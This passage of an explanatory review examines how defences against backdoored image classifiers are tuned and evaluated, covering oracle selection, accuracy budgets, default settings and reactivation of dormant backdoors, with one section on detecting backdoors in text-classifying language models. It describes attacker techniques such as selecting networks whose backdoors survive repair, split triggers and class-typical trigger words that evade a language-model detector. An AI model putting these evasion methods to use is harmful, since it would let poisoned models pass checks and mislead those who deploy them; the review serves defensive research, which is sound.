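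Accuracy loss is also a poor guide to how much of the backdoor is gone. Among variants of the Post-it network that the attacker trained differently, one lost only 0.3 points of accuracy when its whole backdoor was removed. Another lost 3.5 points, yet its ASR fell by only 66 points. The amount of validation data also had an inconsistent effect. On the original Post-it network, the same rule and budget left an ASR of 13.4% with all the validation data, but 0% with three quarters of it.

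The defender still has to decide how much accuracy loss to allow. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023), a study of how attackers trade robustness against the risk of detection, allows 2 points throughout and recommends that other researchers state a limit too. With this limit and 1% clean data, the study's repair method worked against all six previously published attacks tested on CIFAR-10. It failed to remove most backdoors from CLIP, a much larger model that OpenAI trained on images and captions, where a full repair sometimes reduced accuracy by up to 8 points.

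How much accuracy the defender has to give up also depends on how many images the attacker poisoned. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and Kerschbaum lost about 1 point of accuracy when repairing a network trained on ten poisoned images, and nearly 2 points when repairing one trained on 2,000. A defender who doesn't know the number of poisoned images can't tell whether a given limit on accuracy loss is too low or higher than necessary.

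### Tuning the repair on a planted backdoor

A defender can measure the ASR of a backdoor they planted themselves. Lukas and Kerschbaum use this to choose settings for five repair methods:

1. Copy the suspect model and fine-tune the copy on trusted images, some of which carry a known BadNets trigger and the wrong label.
2. Repair the copy with many combinations of settings, measuring clean accuracy and the ASR of the known trigger each time.
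3. Choose the settings that give the lowest ASR without losing more than 2 points of accuracy.
4. Use these settings to repair the suspect model.

They tried more than 20 combinations per method on each dataset, and searched again whenever the network type or the amount of trusted data changed. They then used the same chosen settings against every attack. This is a more direct test than measuring the strength of a repair, because the defender sees whether a backdoor disappears. It also avoids losing more accuracy than necessary when a mild repair is enough.

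However, the real backdoor may be harder to remove than the planted one. The table shows the ASR remaining after repair on CIFAR-10 with 1% clean data. Pivotal Tuning, Lukas and Kerschbaum's own repair method, keeps the weights close to their original values while pushing the model's internal representations away from the original ones. Weight decay is ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty on large weights.

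| Real attack | No repair | Pivotal Tuning | Weight decay | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 3% | 13% | 13% |
| Patch with random parts hidden | 100% | 0% | 12% | 53% |
| Faint picture with random parts hidden | 94% | 0% | 45% | 72% |
| Pattern computed to mislead classifiers | 98% | 1% | 64% | 95% |

The settings for Pivotal Tuning worked against all four attacks. The weight decay settings did fairly well against the two patches, which resemble the planted trigger, but much worse against the other two triggers. More clean data narrowed this gap, and with 5% of the training data, weight decay left an attack success rate of 8% to 13% against all four attacks. For Neural Cleanse, the type of trigger probably matters more than the settings, because the method searches for a small fixed pattern however the defender tunes it.

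Tuning on a similar trigger does not guarantee success either. Neural Attention Distillation left an ASR of 98% against the real BadNets attack, even though the defender had tuned it on a BadNets backdoor. Perhaps no settings in the search could remove the backdoor within 2 points. The planted backdoor may also have been easier to remove, because the defender added it after training with a small dataset, while the attacker trained the CIFAR-10 networks from scratch on poisoned data.

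An attacker who expects this kind of tuning can choose a backdoor that behaves differently from the planted one. Lukas and Kerschbaum split a trigger into eight distinct pieces, put one piece on each poisoned training image and showed the model all eight together when attacking. Pivotal Tuning weakened the link between each piece and the target class, but the combined pieces still succeeded at least 35% of the time. In another attack, they controlled the training process and confined the backdoor to a small random subset of the weights. This attack still succeeded at least 75% of the time after tuning. The defender had 5% clean data in both cases.

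Lukas and Kerschbaum's results may also be a little optimistic. They measured each model repeatedly during the repair and defined a method's effectiveness as the lowest ASR it reached within the accuracy limit. If they picked the best measurement from each run, they used the real trigger to decide when to stop. A defender who can't see that trigger would have to use the planted backdoor to choose the stopping point as well as the settings.

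A defender could reduce the risk of a mismatch by planting several kinds of backdoor, such as a patch, a faint overlay and a warp, and choosing settings that remove all of them. This would take more computing time and probably lower the model's accuracy further, and the attacker could still invent another kind.

#### Planted triggers in language models

Defenders can also use planted backdoors to tune a detector. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *CSO-LLM* for language models that classify text. Their detector searches for words that make the model choose a particular class when added to a prompt. Many ordinary words have this effect; adding "captivating" to a film review, for example, makes a positive verdict more likely in any model. The detector therefore penalises words that change the model's internal representation in the same way as genuine examples of the class.

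The defender must choose which layer of the model to examine and how heavily to weight the penalty. They fine-tune ten copies of the suspect model on clean examples and plant a backdoor with the meaningless trigger "nb cf" in ten more. They choose the layer where this trigger's effect differs most from that of genuine examples. They then choose the penalty weight that lets them detect the most planted backdoors while raising false alarms on fewer than 10% of the clean copies.

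Li and colleagues point out that most earlier detectors for language models require known clean models for tuning. A user who already had a clean model for the task could use that one.

The settings worked on some quite different triggers. In one test, Li and colleagues used a version of Qwen3 that sorted questions into seven topics. The slower of their two detectors caught nine or ten of every ten backdoored models, whether the trigger was "mb" or the ordinary phrase "Tell me seriously", and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models. Without the penalty, it identified no backdoor correctly and flagged all ten clean models.

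The detector failed when the trigger consisted of words typical of the target class. In a model that classified reviews as positive or not, it found the backdoor in all ten cases when the trigger was "magnificent", but in none when it was "fabulous magnificent". The penalty made the backdoor harder to find because it steered the search away from these words. Tuning on "nb cf" could not reveal the problem, since those letters have no connection with positive reviews.

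Li and colleagues reply that this attack is less stealthy. Other positive words also activated the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, and the ONION filter could remove both trigger words from inputs with a 4% drop in clean accuracy. This is a reasonable argument for using both methods together, but a user who relied only on the check before deployment would have accepted all ten backdoored models.

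If the suspect model already has a backdoor, the ten "clean" copies would probably inherit it. A detector that correctly flagged the backdoor would then seem to be raising false alarms, and the defender might choose a weight that hides it. Li and colleagues' good detection results suggest that this did not happen often in their tests.

### Using published defaults

The easiest option is to copy the settings from a paper or its code. The developers could measure the ASR in their own tests, so the default settings were often chosen partly by oracle selection. The defender can then benefit from measurements they could not make themselves. But settings that suited the developers' model and data also have to suit the defender's.

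Lukas and Kerschbaum searched for the best settings and found that they can differ greatly between datasets. With 1% clean data, the best pruning rate for Fine-Pruning was 96% on CIFAR-10 and 73% on ImageNet. For Pivotal Tuning, the best weight for the penalty on similar representations was 5,000 times larger on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

Learning rates are especially hard to copy because a suitable value depends on the network and on the algorithm that updates its weights. The attackers' learning rates in the NNoculation experiments ranged from 0.0001 to 1, so Veldanda and colleagues start from the attacker's rate and try multiples of it. If the supplier doesn't reveal this rate or lies about it, the defender has to find a starting point by trial and error.

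A default setting is safer to use if its developers have shown that the exact value matters little. For example, Xie and colleagues train BaDExpert's backdoor expert with a learning rate of 0.0001 and report that detection changes little across the other rates they tried.

A defender cannot tell from the validation data whether default settings have left the backdoor in place. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), an audit of how benchmarks measure accuracy losses, found that the same fine-tuning settings left an average attack success rate of 1.5% in one experimental setup and 37% in another. Before relying on the defaults, a defender could test them on a planted backdoor.

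### Oracle selection in benchmarks

Researchers can legitimately use oracle selection to compare what each method could achieve with its best possible settings, so that no method loses merely because somebody tuned it badly. But the comparison doesn't show the results a user would get.

Xu and colleagues examined how BackdoorBench, the benchmark described earlier, sets the threshold for Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which gives each neuron a score and removes those below the threshold. BackdoorBench tries a range of thresholds and measures clean accuracy and ASR for each. Among the thresholds that reduce clean accuracy by less than a tenth of its original value, it keeps the one with the lowest ASR on the test set. A real defender could not do this, because measuring ASR requires the trigger.

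Xu and colleagues had saved the results for every threshold, so they could apply a different rule without running the defence again. Without using the ASR, they chose the highest threshold within the same accuracy budget, which is the one that removes the most neurons.

On backdoored models, the two rules chose the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs. For BadNets, both reduced the ASR to 5% or less in all eleven models. In this experiment, a defender could therefore have removed the backdoor just as reliably without seeing the trigger.

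The difference appeared when Xu and colleagues repaired matching models that had no working backdoor. ANP lowered the accuracy of the models matched to BadNets by an average of 2.49 points with BackdoorBench's rule and 6.44 points with the rule that ignores ASR. For the models matched to WaNet, the warping attack, the losses were 1.78 and 6.79 points. Xu and colleagues had predicted that the two rules would agree to within a point for BadNets.

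A clean model has no backdoor to remove, so its measured ASR reflects only a few accidental errors. BackdoorBench's rule picks the threshold with the fewest of these errors, which often removes hardly any neurons, so the repair appears to reduce accuracy very little. A defender who cannot see the ASR does not know that the model is clean and will keep pruning until the budget runs out. The 6.44 points are therefore a better estimate of the accuracy that would be lost by applying this repair to a clean model as a precaution.

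Using a smaller budget to avoid this problem can leave the backdoor in place. In separate experiments with a BadNets trigger, Xu and colleagues ran ANP with a budget of 2 points. It removed the backdoor from only three of 14 models, and the average ASR was still 51%. These results are not directly comparable with the BackdoorBench tests, which used different networks and amounts of poisoning, but together they suggest that no single budget both does little harm to clean models and is large enough for every backdoored one.

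### What quarantined inputs can add after deployment

Once attacks begin, quarantined inputs give the defender some evidence about the real trigger. To choose between several repaired networks, the defender could run each one on these inputs and count how often it gives the same answer as the original backdoored network. Frequent agreement would suggest that much of the backdoor remains.

This count is only a rough substitute for ASR. In NNoculation, an input enters quarantine only if the repaired network in service disagrees with the original. That network would therefore score 0% on its own quarantine even if 40% of attacks were still succeeding. Other candidates' scores would be more informative, but would cover only the triggered inputs that were easiest to catch. Clean images in the quarantine add further error, because the original network classified some of them correctly and a good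 repair should agree with it on those.

The trigger that NNoculation reconstructs would allow a better test. A defender could add it to clean validation images held out of the retraining and count how many the repaired network assigns to the attacker's class. This is similar to tuning on a planted backdoor, except that the trigger comes from the attacker. The test is only as reliable as the reconstruction, as the misleading pruning result in the Neural Cleanse experiments showed.

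The defender also has to set the filter's own threshold, which still requires clean data. Suppose they want BaDExpert, which rejects inputs with low scores, to reject 1% of clean ones. With 2,000 representative images, the threshold depends on the 20 lowest scores, and the true false alarm rate will usually be within half a percentage point of the target. With 200 images, the threshold depends on only the two lowest scores, and the true rate has about a 9% chance of exceeding 2%.

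The defender should not set the threshold using the same images that trained the filter's two copies of the model. On those images, the fine-tuned copy would assign unusually high probability to the correct labels, and the backdoor expert would assign them unusually low probability. The images' scores would then be too high, so the defender would set the threshold too high and reject more clean inputs than planned.

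A filter can remain ineffective even when the defender accepts more false alarms. In Xie and colleagues' tests, STRIP rejected about 10% of clean inputs but reduced WaNet's success rate only from 93.7% to 86.9%. A defender could not discover this failure by inspecting quarantined inputs, because they include only the attacks that the filter caught.

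## How far settings change published results

Three papers report results for Fine-Pruning against the sunglasses backdoor, all using the YouTube face dataset and the DeepID network design. Liu and colleagues, who invented the method, removed the backdoor completely in 2018. Veldanda and Garg reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.97% after Fine-Pruning in 2020, and Veldanda and colleagues reported 30.12% in 2021.

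The first gap probably arose because the attacker trained the 2018 network with different settings. That cannot explain the second gap, because the two later papers almost certainly used the same network. Both report a clean accuracy of 97.89% and an ASR of 99.98% for the undefended network, and Veldanda and Garg worked on both papers.

### One defence with two sets of scores

Other results are similar to the sunglasses result. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent, for the six single-trigger networks that appear in both papers.

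| Task and trigger | Undefended | Fine-Pruning, 2020 | Fine-Pruning, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all-to-all | 97.8 / 95.9 | 97.6 / 57.4 | 91.3 / 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, two shapes | 87.7 / 99.9 | 88.3 / 99.6 | 78.8 / 42.3 |
| Traffic signs, Post-it | 95.5 / 99.8 | 94.6 / 99.7 | 92.3 / 24.1 |
| Traffic signs, colour filter | 95.1 / 90.1 | 95.4 / 45.5 | 88.4 / 3.8 |
| Faces, sunglasses | 97.9 / 100 | 97.2 / 96.0 | 91.4 / 30.1 |
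| Faces, lipstick | 97.2 / 91.5 | 97.9 / 90.5 | 91.6 / 1.7 |

In the 2020 results, Fine-Pruning barely reduced accuracy on average across six networks and left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 81%. In the 2021 results, it reduced accuracy by an average of 6.2 percentage points and left an average ASR of 17%. Veldanda and Garg counted a defense as successful if the ASR fell below 20%, a threshold they called generous. None of the six networks met it in 2020, but three would have with the 2021 scores.

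Neither paper explains the change. The most likely reason is that the team accepted a larger loss of accuracy the second time, but this is an inference from the numbers.

Deeper pruning alone would probably not have been enough. In the first version of the NNoculation paper, Veldanda and colleagues tried pruning without fine-tuning on three nearly identical networks (sunglasses, lipstick and Post-it). When they stopped at about the same clean accuracy as their own method's repaired networks, between 93% and 96%, the ASR was still at least 99.4%. They had to prune until clean accuracy fell to 17% or less to remove the backdoor. So the fine-tuning step probably changed too, perhaps through a higher learning rate.

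The Neural Cleanse scores for these networks are the same in both papers. Neural Cleanse repairs never lowered accuracy by more than 2.2 points, while Fine-Pruning lowered it by 3.2 to 8.9 points in 2021. Differences between the two methods' attack success rates therefore partly reflect how much accuracy each was allowed to lose.

Changing the STRIP filter's setting had a smaller effect. Rejecting 5% of clean inputs instead of 3% reduced the share of sunglasses images it missed from 10.3% to 7.6%.

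### NNoculation with a larger and a smaller accuracy budget

NNoculation's own scores moved in the opposite direction between versions. In the first version, Veldanda and colleagues report that noise retraining, the pre-deployment repair, leaves an attack success rate of roughly 2% to 8%. In the final version, the range is 0% to 43%.

Part of this is because they later added the ImageNet network, which produced the 43% figure. The original range also covers only three of the four networks in the first version. It omits a CIFAR-10 network with a combination trigger, which had an ASR of 24.8% after noise retraining.

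The accuracy budget also changed, from 5 percentage points to 3. For the other three networks, the first version gives accuracy and ASR for every combination of learning rate and noise. Readers can therefore isolate the effect of the budget by applying the selection rule described earlier (highest learning rate first, then most noise) to the same repaired networks with each budget.

For the sunglasses trigger, the original network's accuracy on the defender's images was 97.42%. If the defender allows a 5-point drop, accuracy must be at least 92.42%, and the rule selects a network with an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.0%. Allowing only a 3-point drop raises the minimum to 94.42%, which rules out the higher learning rates, and the selected network has an ASR of 53.6%. The two middle columns below give the results for all three triggers.

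| Trigger | First version, as published | Same networks, 5-point budget | Same networks, 3-point budget | Final version, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 8.5% | 8.0% | 53.6% | 35.2% |
| Lipstick | 3.3% | 9.1% | 19.4% | 32.3% |
| Post-it | 2.3% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 13.4% |

For the sunglasses, two points of accuracy separate a repair that looks nearly complete from one that lets through half of all attacks. For the Post-it, the budget makes no difference because the rule picks the same network both times. The rise to 13.4% in the final version must therefore have another cause, such as different backdoored networks, different data or chance.

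The first two columns differ when they should match. The published choices for the sunglasses and the Post-it lost 5.2 and 5.4 points on the defender's images, slightly more than the rule allows. For lipstick, the published network was retrained at a learning rate of 3, although one retrained at 6 also qualified. These departures from the rule are small, but following it for lipstick would have nearly tripled the reported ASR.

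On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after noise retraining fell from 24.8% in the earlier version to 4.4% in the later one. Both repairs lowered test accuracy by a little over four points, so a difference in accuracy loss can't explain the improvement. The trigger also changed from a red circle and yellow square to a red square and yellow triangle, which may have contributed.

Another comparison in the first version is hard to interpret for a similar reason. After the second repair, the sunglasses network's clean accuracy was 94.3% when the team had chosen the first repair by oracle selection and 92.9% when they had used their rule. However, the oracle figures match runs in which half of all inputs carried the trigger, while the rule's figures match runs in which a fifth did. The higher accuracy may be due as much to the extra triggered images as to the choice of repair.

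### The attacker's settings

The attacker also chooses the learning rate, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and how to prepare the images. Defenders rarely know these choices. Veldanda and Garg varied them, along with batch size and starting weights, to find the sunglasses network described earlier, which defeats Fine-Pruning. They do not report how much each choice contributed.

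Veldanda and colleagues give more detail for their own method. The table shows the ASR that remained after noise retraining with the 5-point budget, both in the ordinary networks and in the 11 variants mentioned earlier. A dash means they did not report that combination.

| Change to the attacker's training | Sunglasses | Lipstick | Post-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Batches of 256 images instead of 1,283 | 6.5% | 1.6% | – |
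| Clean and triggered images together from the start | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Raw pixel values | – | 30.9% | 1.8% |
| Raw pixel values, Adam optimiser, learning rate 0.001 | 30.5% | 2.3% | – |
| Learning rate 0.003 instead of 0.001 | – | – | 12.2% |
| SGD optimiser, learning rate 0.01 | – | – | 0% |

Most networks in this field receive pixel values divided by 255, which scales them to between 0 and 1. Leaving them at 0 to 255 raised the lipstick backdoor's ASR after repair from 3.3% to 30.9%. Changing the optimiser and learning rate as well lowered it to 2.3%, but the same three changes raised the sunglasses backdoor's ASR to 30.5%. No setting in the table is bad for the defender with every backdoor, so a defender could not just watch for a suspicious one. Each cell comes from only one network, so some of the variation may also be chance.

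This matters because the attacker has the trigger, and so can train a dozen backdoored networks, run a published defence on each, measure the real ASR and upload the network whose backdoor survives best. Testing one network per trigger estimates how well a defence works against an attacker who doesn't select a network this way. For an attacker who does, the largest number in each column is a better guide, although it covers only a handful of variants.

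*Mithridates* (2023), a study of how people can make their own training more resistant to poisoning, notes that learning rates and batch sizes that stop a backdoor from taking hold can also badly damage accuracy on the main task. The attacker here wants settings that help the backdoor survive, and these reduced accuracy little or not at all. The two face-recognition variants that kept an ASR of about 30% after repair had clean accuracies of 97.7% and 98.5% before it, against 97.8% and 97.2% for the ordinary versions.

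Veldanda and Garg suggest treating the problem as a game. The researcher would search for the attacker's best settings against the defence, then for the defence's best settings against that attack, and look for a point where neither side gains by changing its settings. The resulting score would be much more reliable, but this requires training many more networks, which may be why so few papers attempt anything like it.

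The number of triggers in a network and the class each one targets can affect results as much as the training settings. In the same 2020 tests, two face-recognition networks had the same three triggers. In the network where all three shared one target class, the sunglasses trigger still worked 94.9% of the time after Fine-Pruning. Fine-Pruning fully disabled that trigger in the other network, where each trigger had its own target, but the coloured-eyebrows trigger still worked 82.3% of the time.

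### Attack success as a function of the accuracy cutoff

Since the result depends so heavily on the accuracy budget, researchers could report results for a range of budgets instead of one, as Lukas and Kerschbaum argue. They point out that a defender can always remove a backdoor by resetting the weights, which also makes the model useless, and that the best compromise between accuracy and backdoor removal depends on what the model is for. When they need a single number, they subtract ASR from clean accuracy. Fine-Pruning's score on this measure rose from 1.2 in 2020 to 61.3 in 2021 on the sunglasses network. The measure gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR, which will not suit every use.

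Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) plotted part of such a curve in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*. Their attack gives one model a backdoor to every class. The trigger is a small grid of black and white squares that encodes 30 features of the class the attacker wants. Similar classes have similar triggers, so training images poisoned for one class also help the attack on others. With 2,000 of about 1.3 million training images poisoned, the attacker could make the model assign an ImageNet image to a chosen class 80.1% of the time, averaged over all 1,000 classes.

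They then tried four repairs with 1% clean data, using settings that Lukas and Kerschbaum had tuned on a BadNets backdoor, and stopped any repair that lowered accuracy by more than 2 points. The attack success rate fell only to between 70% and 74%. In a network trained with 8,000 poisoned images, the best repair lowered it only from 95.7% to 95.3%.

When Schneider and colleagues let fine-tuning reduce accuracy further, the ASR fell roughly in a straight line, so a single published ASR depends mostly on the accuracy cutoff the researchers chose. In Liu and colleagues' original pruning experiments, the ASR dropped sharply at a certain point, so any cutoff that allowed enough accuracy loss to reach that point gave about the same ASR.

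If fine-tuning used its full 2-point accuracy allowance to reduce the ASR from 80.1% to 70.3%, it removed roughly 5 points of ASR for each point of accuracy lost. If that rate held, removing the backdoor entirely would lower accuracy by about 16 points, in a network that starts at 69%. Neural Cleanse hardly lowers accuracy, so a more generous cutoff does not help it.

The cutoff also left one defence, Fine-Pruning, with almost no pruning. Schneider and colleagues adopted a pruning rate that they list as 10%, but it lowered accuracy too much, so they reduced it to 0.1%, the highest rate that met the cutoff. The layer they pruned has 512 filters in the standard version of their network, ResNet-18, so 0.1% is at most one filter. Their Fine-Pruning result is therefore in effect a second result for fine-tuning, and it is little evidence of how well pruning works.

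A defender can use more clean data instead of accepting a larger loss of accuracy, but this takes a lot of data. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor completely, with accuracy falling by no more than 2 points, once the defender had about 40% of the training set, or 512,466 checked images. Few people with that much trustworthy data would need to download a model, because they could train their own.

Changing a single setting can shift a repair's balance between preserving accuracy and removing the backdoor. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) tests one repair on CIFAR-10 at four learning rates. At 0.001, the repair kept the most accuracy but failed against some strong attacks, including Blend, and at 0.1 it damaged accuracy badly. The default of 0.01 gave the best balance, but determining this required measuring the attack success rate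 (ASR).

### Default settings in about 3,000 runs

The review by Abad and colleagues tests what happens when nobody adjusts the settings. It covers 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, most of them from nine leading AI and security conferences. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Around 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attack. About 48% of the papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences report clean accuracy, while about 65% and 80%, respectively, report ASR. Some of the papers propose detectors, which are measured in other ways, but a repair's ASR means little without the repaired model's clean accuracy.

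Abad and colleagues tested 15 defences with public code against five attacks, using the default settings in each defence's official code. The tests covered three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), four network designs and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, plus runs without an attack. Of more than 3,000 runs, 2,798 succeeded, and these took over 170 days of computing time.

The results varied greatly with the dataset. This table gives average clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training images.

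| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) | 61.8 / 20.5 | 0.1 / 50.0 |
| I-BAU | 38.6 / 25.9 | 1.7 / 4.4 |
| BaDExpert | 82.2 / 87.9 | 76.9 / 69.0 |
| SCALE-UP | 61.2 / 78.0 | 19.0 / 87.1 |
| MetaSift | 12.2 / 47.5 | 71.1 / 0.5 |

MetaSift, which searches the training data for a clean subset, was the only method that worked well on ImageNet, but it was among the worst on CIFAR-100. Someone who downloads a finished model without its training data cannot use it. BaDExpert kept accuracy high but stopped few attacks, although its developers had reported an average attack success rate (ASR) of 5.1% on CIFAR-10. The averages are rough because they combine different networks and attacks and leave out runs that crashed or timed out.

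NAD's default settings were far too strong for ImageNet. They reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is what random guessing would achieve with 1,000 classes. Schneider and colleagues also ran NAD on an ImageNet network, with settings adapted to that dataset, and lost no more than 2 points of accuracy. However, those settings were too weak for the attack they tested, and the backdoor survived almost intact.

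#### A score for consistency

To measure how much a defence's performance depends on the dataset, Abad and colleagues introduce the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For a defence *d*, it is:

MADS(d) = 1 ÷ (E · |D|) · Σ |ASR(d, e, i) − μ(d, e)|

Here *e* is an experiment (one combination of attack, network and poisoning rate), *E* is the number of experiments, *i* is a dataset, |D| is the number of datasets, and μ is the experiment's average ASR across datasets. The sum runs over every experiment and dataset. A score of 0 means that each experiment's ASR was the same on every dataset, and a higher score means that it varied more.

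Most defences varied a lot. Only I-BAU and two methods that act during training, PDB and Trap and Replace, had a MADS close to zero. But a low MADS does not mean that a defence works. On ImageNet, I-BAU reduced clean accuracy to 1% or 2%, Trap and Replace reduced it to about 14%, and PDB failed altogether. A ruined network that guesses at random among 1,000 classes picks the attacker's class about once in 1,000 tries, so its ASR is close to zero whatever the trigger. If the defence also achieves a low ASR on the easier datasets, its MADS will be close to zero too.

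A ruined network can also have a high ASR. If it gives the same answer to every image, its ASR is 100% when that answer is the target class and 0% otherwise. NAD's average of exactly 50% on ImageNet would make sense if half of the ruined networks always answered with the target class. A defence that never stopped any attack would also score 0 on MADS if the attack always succeeded.

The score also reflects differences between the attacks themselves. Without any defence, the Blend attack on ResNet-18 had an average ASR of 100% on MNIST, 51.2% on CIFAR-100 and 84.7% on ImageNet. These results differ from their mean of 78.6% by about 18 points on average, so MADS is about 18 even with no defence. MADS would be more informative if it measured the share of the original ASR that each defence removed, alongside the accuracy lost.

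#### Variation between repeated runs

Some results vary between runs even when the settings stay the same. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against a BadNets attack on CIFAR-100, with the same network design and 0.5% of images poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences.

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), another survey with its own experiments, found a similar problem in repairs based on fine-tuning. It explains that these methods solve complicated optimisation problems with very few clean images, so they easily overfit to those images. A small gap between two defences tested once each is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The survey recommends repeating runs and reporting the spread as well as the average.

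#### Are defaults a fair test?

Abad and colleagues call default settings the only fair and realistic choice. Most developers found their settings by experiment and give no clear method for choosing them in a new situation, so users have little basis for choosing other values. If researchers tuned some defences and not others, the comparison would partly reflect how much effort they put into tuning each one. The defaults probably understated what several defences can do, a possibility Abad and colleagues admit.

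Wu and colleagues tested each defence against two attacks on CIFAR-10 while varying one important setting, and found that some defences reach their best results only at specific values. The searches described earlier showed that these values can differ greatly between datasets.

Fairness is a stronger reason than realism for testing defenses at their default settings. A defender can't see the attack success rate (ASR) but can see clean accuracy, and could use it to adjust the defaults. If NAD left an ImageNet model misclassifying 999 pictures in 1,000, the defender would lower the learning rate and try again. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* notes that such tuning can reduce only the loss of accuracy, but that would be enough to prevent the worst failures on ImageNet.

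A fairer and more realistic test would give every defence the same accuracy budget and the same number of attempts to meet it, without access to the ASR. The review's guidelines allow something similar, since they accept tuning if each defence receives equal effort. Researchers would also have to fix the rules in advance, or they could still choose the budget that favours their method. In their audit of accuracy losses, Xu and colleagues set out the experimental setting, the list of defences and the rules for excluding results in a dated protocol before running the eight repeats meant to confirm their findings.

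## Whether a low attack success rate means the backdoor is gone

A repaired network can have a low attack success rate (ASR) for three reasons. The repair may have removed the backdoor. The backdoor may be dormant, so that the original trigger no longer works but a slightly altered trigger or a little more training would reactivate it. Or the repair may have damaged the network so much that its outputs on triggered inputs are wrong, but not the outputs the attacker wanted. The invented figures below show which measurements distinguish these cases.

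| State of the network | ASR | Robust accuracy | ASR after brief retraining on a few triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor removed | 2% | 90% | 4% |
| Backdoor dormant | 2% | 90% | 95% |
| Network damaged | 2% | 15% | could be high or low |

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that receive their correct label, shows whether a repair has damaged the network. Suppose a tester puts the attacker's sticker on 1,000 stop signs, and two repaired networks each classify 20 of them as speed-limit signs, so both have an attack success rate of 2%. The first network classifies 900 of the signs correctly, so its robust accuracy is 90%. The second classifies only 150 correctly and labels the other 830 as warning signs, for a robust accuracy of 15%. Clean accuracy might not reveal this difference, because the clean test images have no stickers. A repair could produce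 the second network by training it to avoid the speed-limit class when the sticker is present, without training it which class to choose instead.

A repair can also damage individual classes without lowering overall clean accuracy. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a CIFAR-100 network whose ASR fell to 0.05% after repair while its clean accuracy rose by 0.72 percentage points. But in each of three runs, the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points of accuracy. With 100 classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.25 points.

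High robust accuracy means that the network classifies most triggered images correctly. The network can do so whether the backdoor has been removed or is only dormant, so high robust accuracy doesn't show that the backdoor is gone.

### Traces of the backdoor after repair

One way to look for a dormant backdoor is to examine the neurons that carried it. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, first found the neurons in a backdoored network that reacted most to the trigger. They then compared the outputs of these neurons on triggered images across the backdoored network *A*, the repaired network *R* and a clean network *C*. Their backdoor existence coefficient is:

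BEC = average over layers of [S(R, A) − S(C, A)] ÷ [1 − S(C, A)]

*S* measures how similar two networks' outputs are, and equals 1 when they match. The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. If a layer's similarity to the backdoored network is 0.8 in the repaired network and 0.5 in the clean one, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

Zhu, Liang and Wu tested six repair methods against seven attacks and found that the coefficient often stayed high when the attack success rate was close to zero. It was especially high for FST, a method that resets the network's final layer before fine-tuning. The reset probably cuts the connection between the backdoor neurons and the output but leaves the neurons largely unchanged.

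Similar neuron outputs do not prove that an attacker could still use the backdoor. Zhu, Liang and Wu therefore searched for small changes to the original trigger that would make it work again without changing the repaired network. They ran the search first with full access to the network's weights, then with only its responses to queries. The table gives average ASRs on CIFAR-10. FT-SAM and SAU are two more repairs based on fine-tuning.

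| Network | Original trigger | Altered trigger, full access | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| Clean network, never poisoned | – | 85.0% | 57.0% |

The other rows should be read in light of the last one, because small, carefully chosen changes to an image can mislead almost any image classifier, with or without a backdoor. When the attacker had full access to the network, such changes succeeded 85.0% of the time against clean networks and an average of 93.9% of the time against repaired ones. When the attacker could only query the network, the gap was about three points (57.0% against 59.9%).

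The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, where the full-access attack succeeded 39.8% of the time against clean networks and 71.0% against repaired ones. Across four combinations of network and dataset, the averages were 61.7% and 79.3%. Repaired networks were therefore more vulnerable, but much of the apparent recovery would have happened without any backdoor.

Zhu, Liang and Wu also tested two ways to repair CLIP, the image-and-caption model. With CleanCLIP, the better of the two, the average attack success rate was 26.8%, but altered triggers raised it to 80.5%.

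A service could try to disrupt such attacks by adding random noise to every input. For one network repaired with FST, this lowered the success rate of the query-based attack from 83.0% to 73.0%, but also reduced clean accuracy from 92.6% to 82.6%.

### How quickly repaired networks relearn

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a test that separates repaired networks from clean ones much better. They retrained each network for five epochs on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one to ten of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. They used so few triggered images because a clean network would also start to learn the backdoor from more. The test therefore measures whether a repaired network learns the backdoor more easily than a clean one.

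The table averages their results over four attacks that had poisoned 5% of the training images.

| Network | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clean network, never poisoned | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
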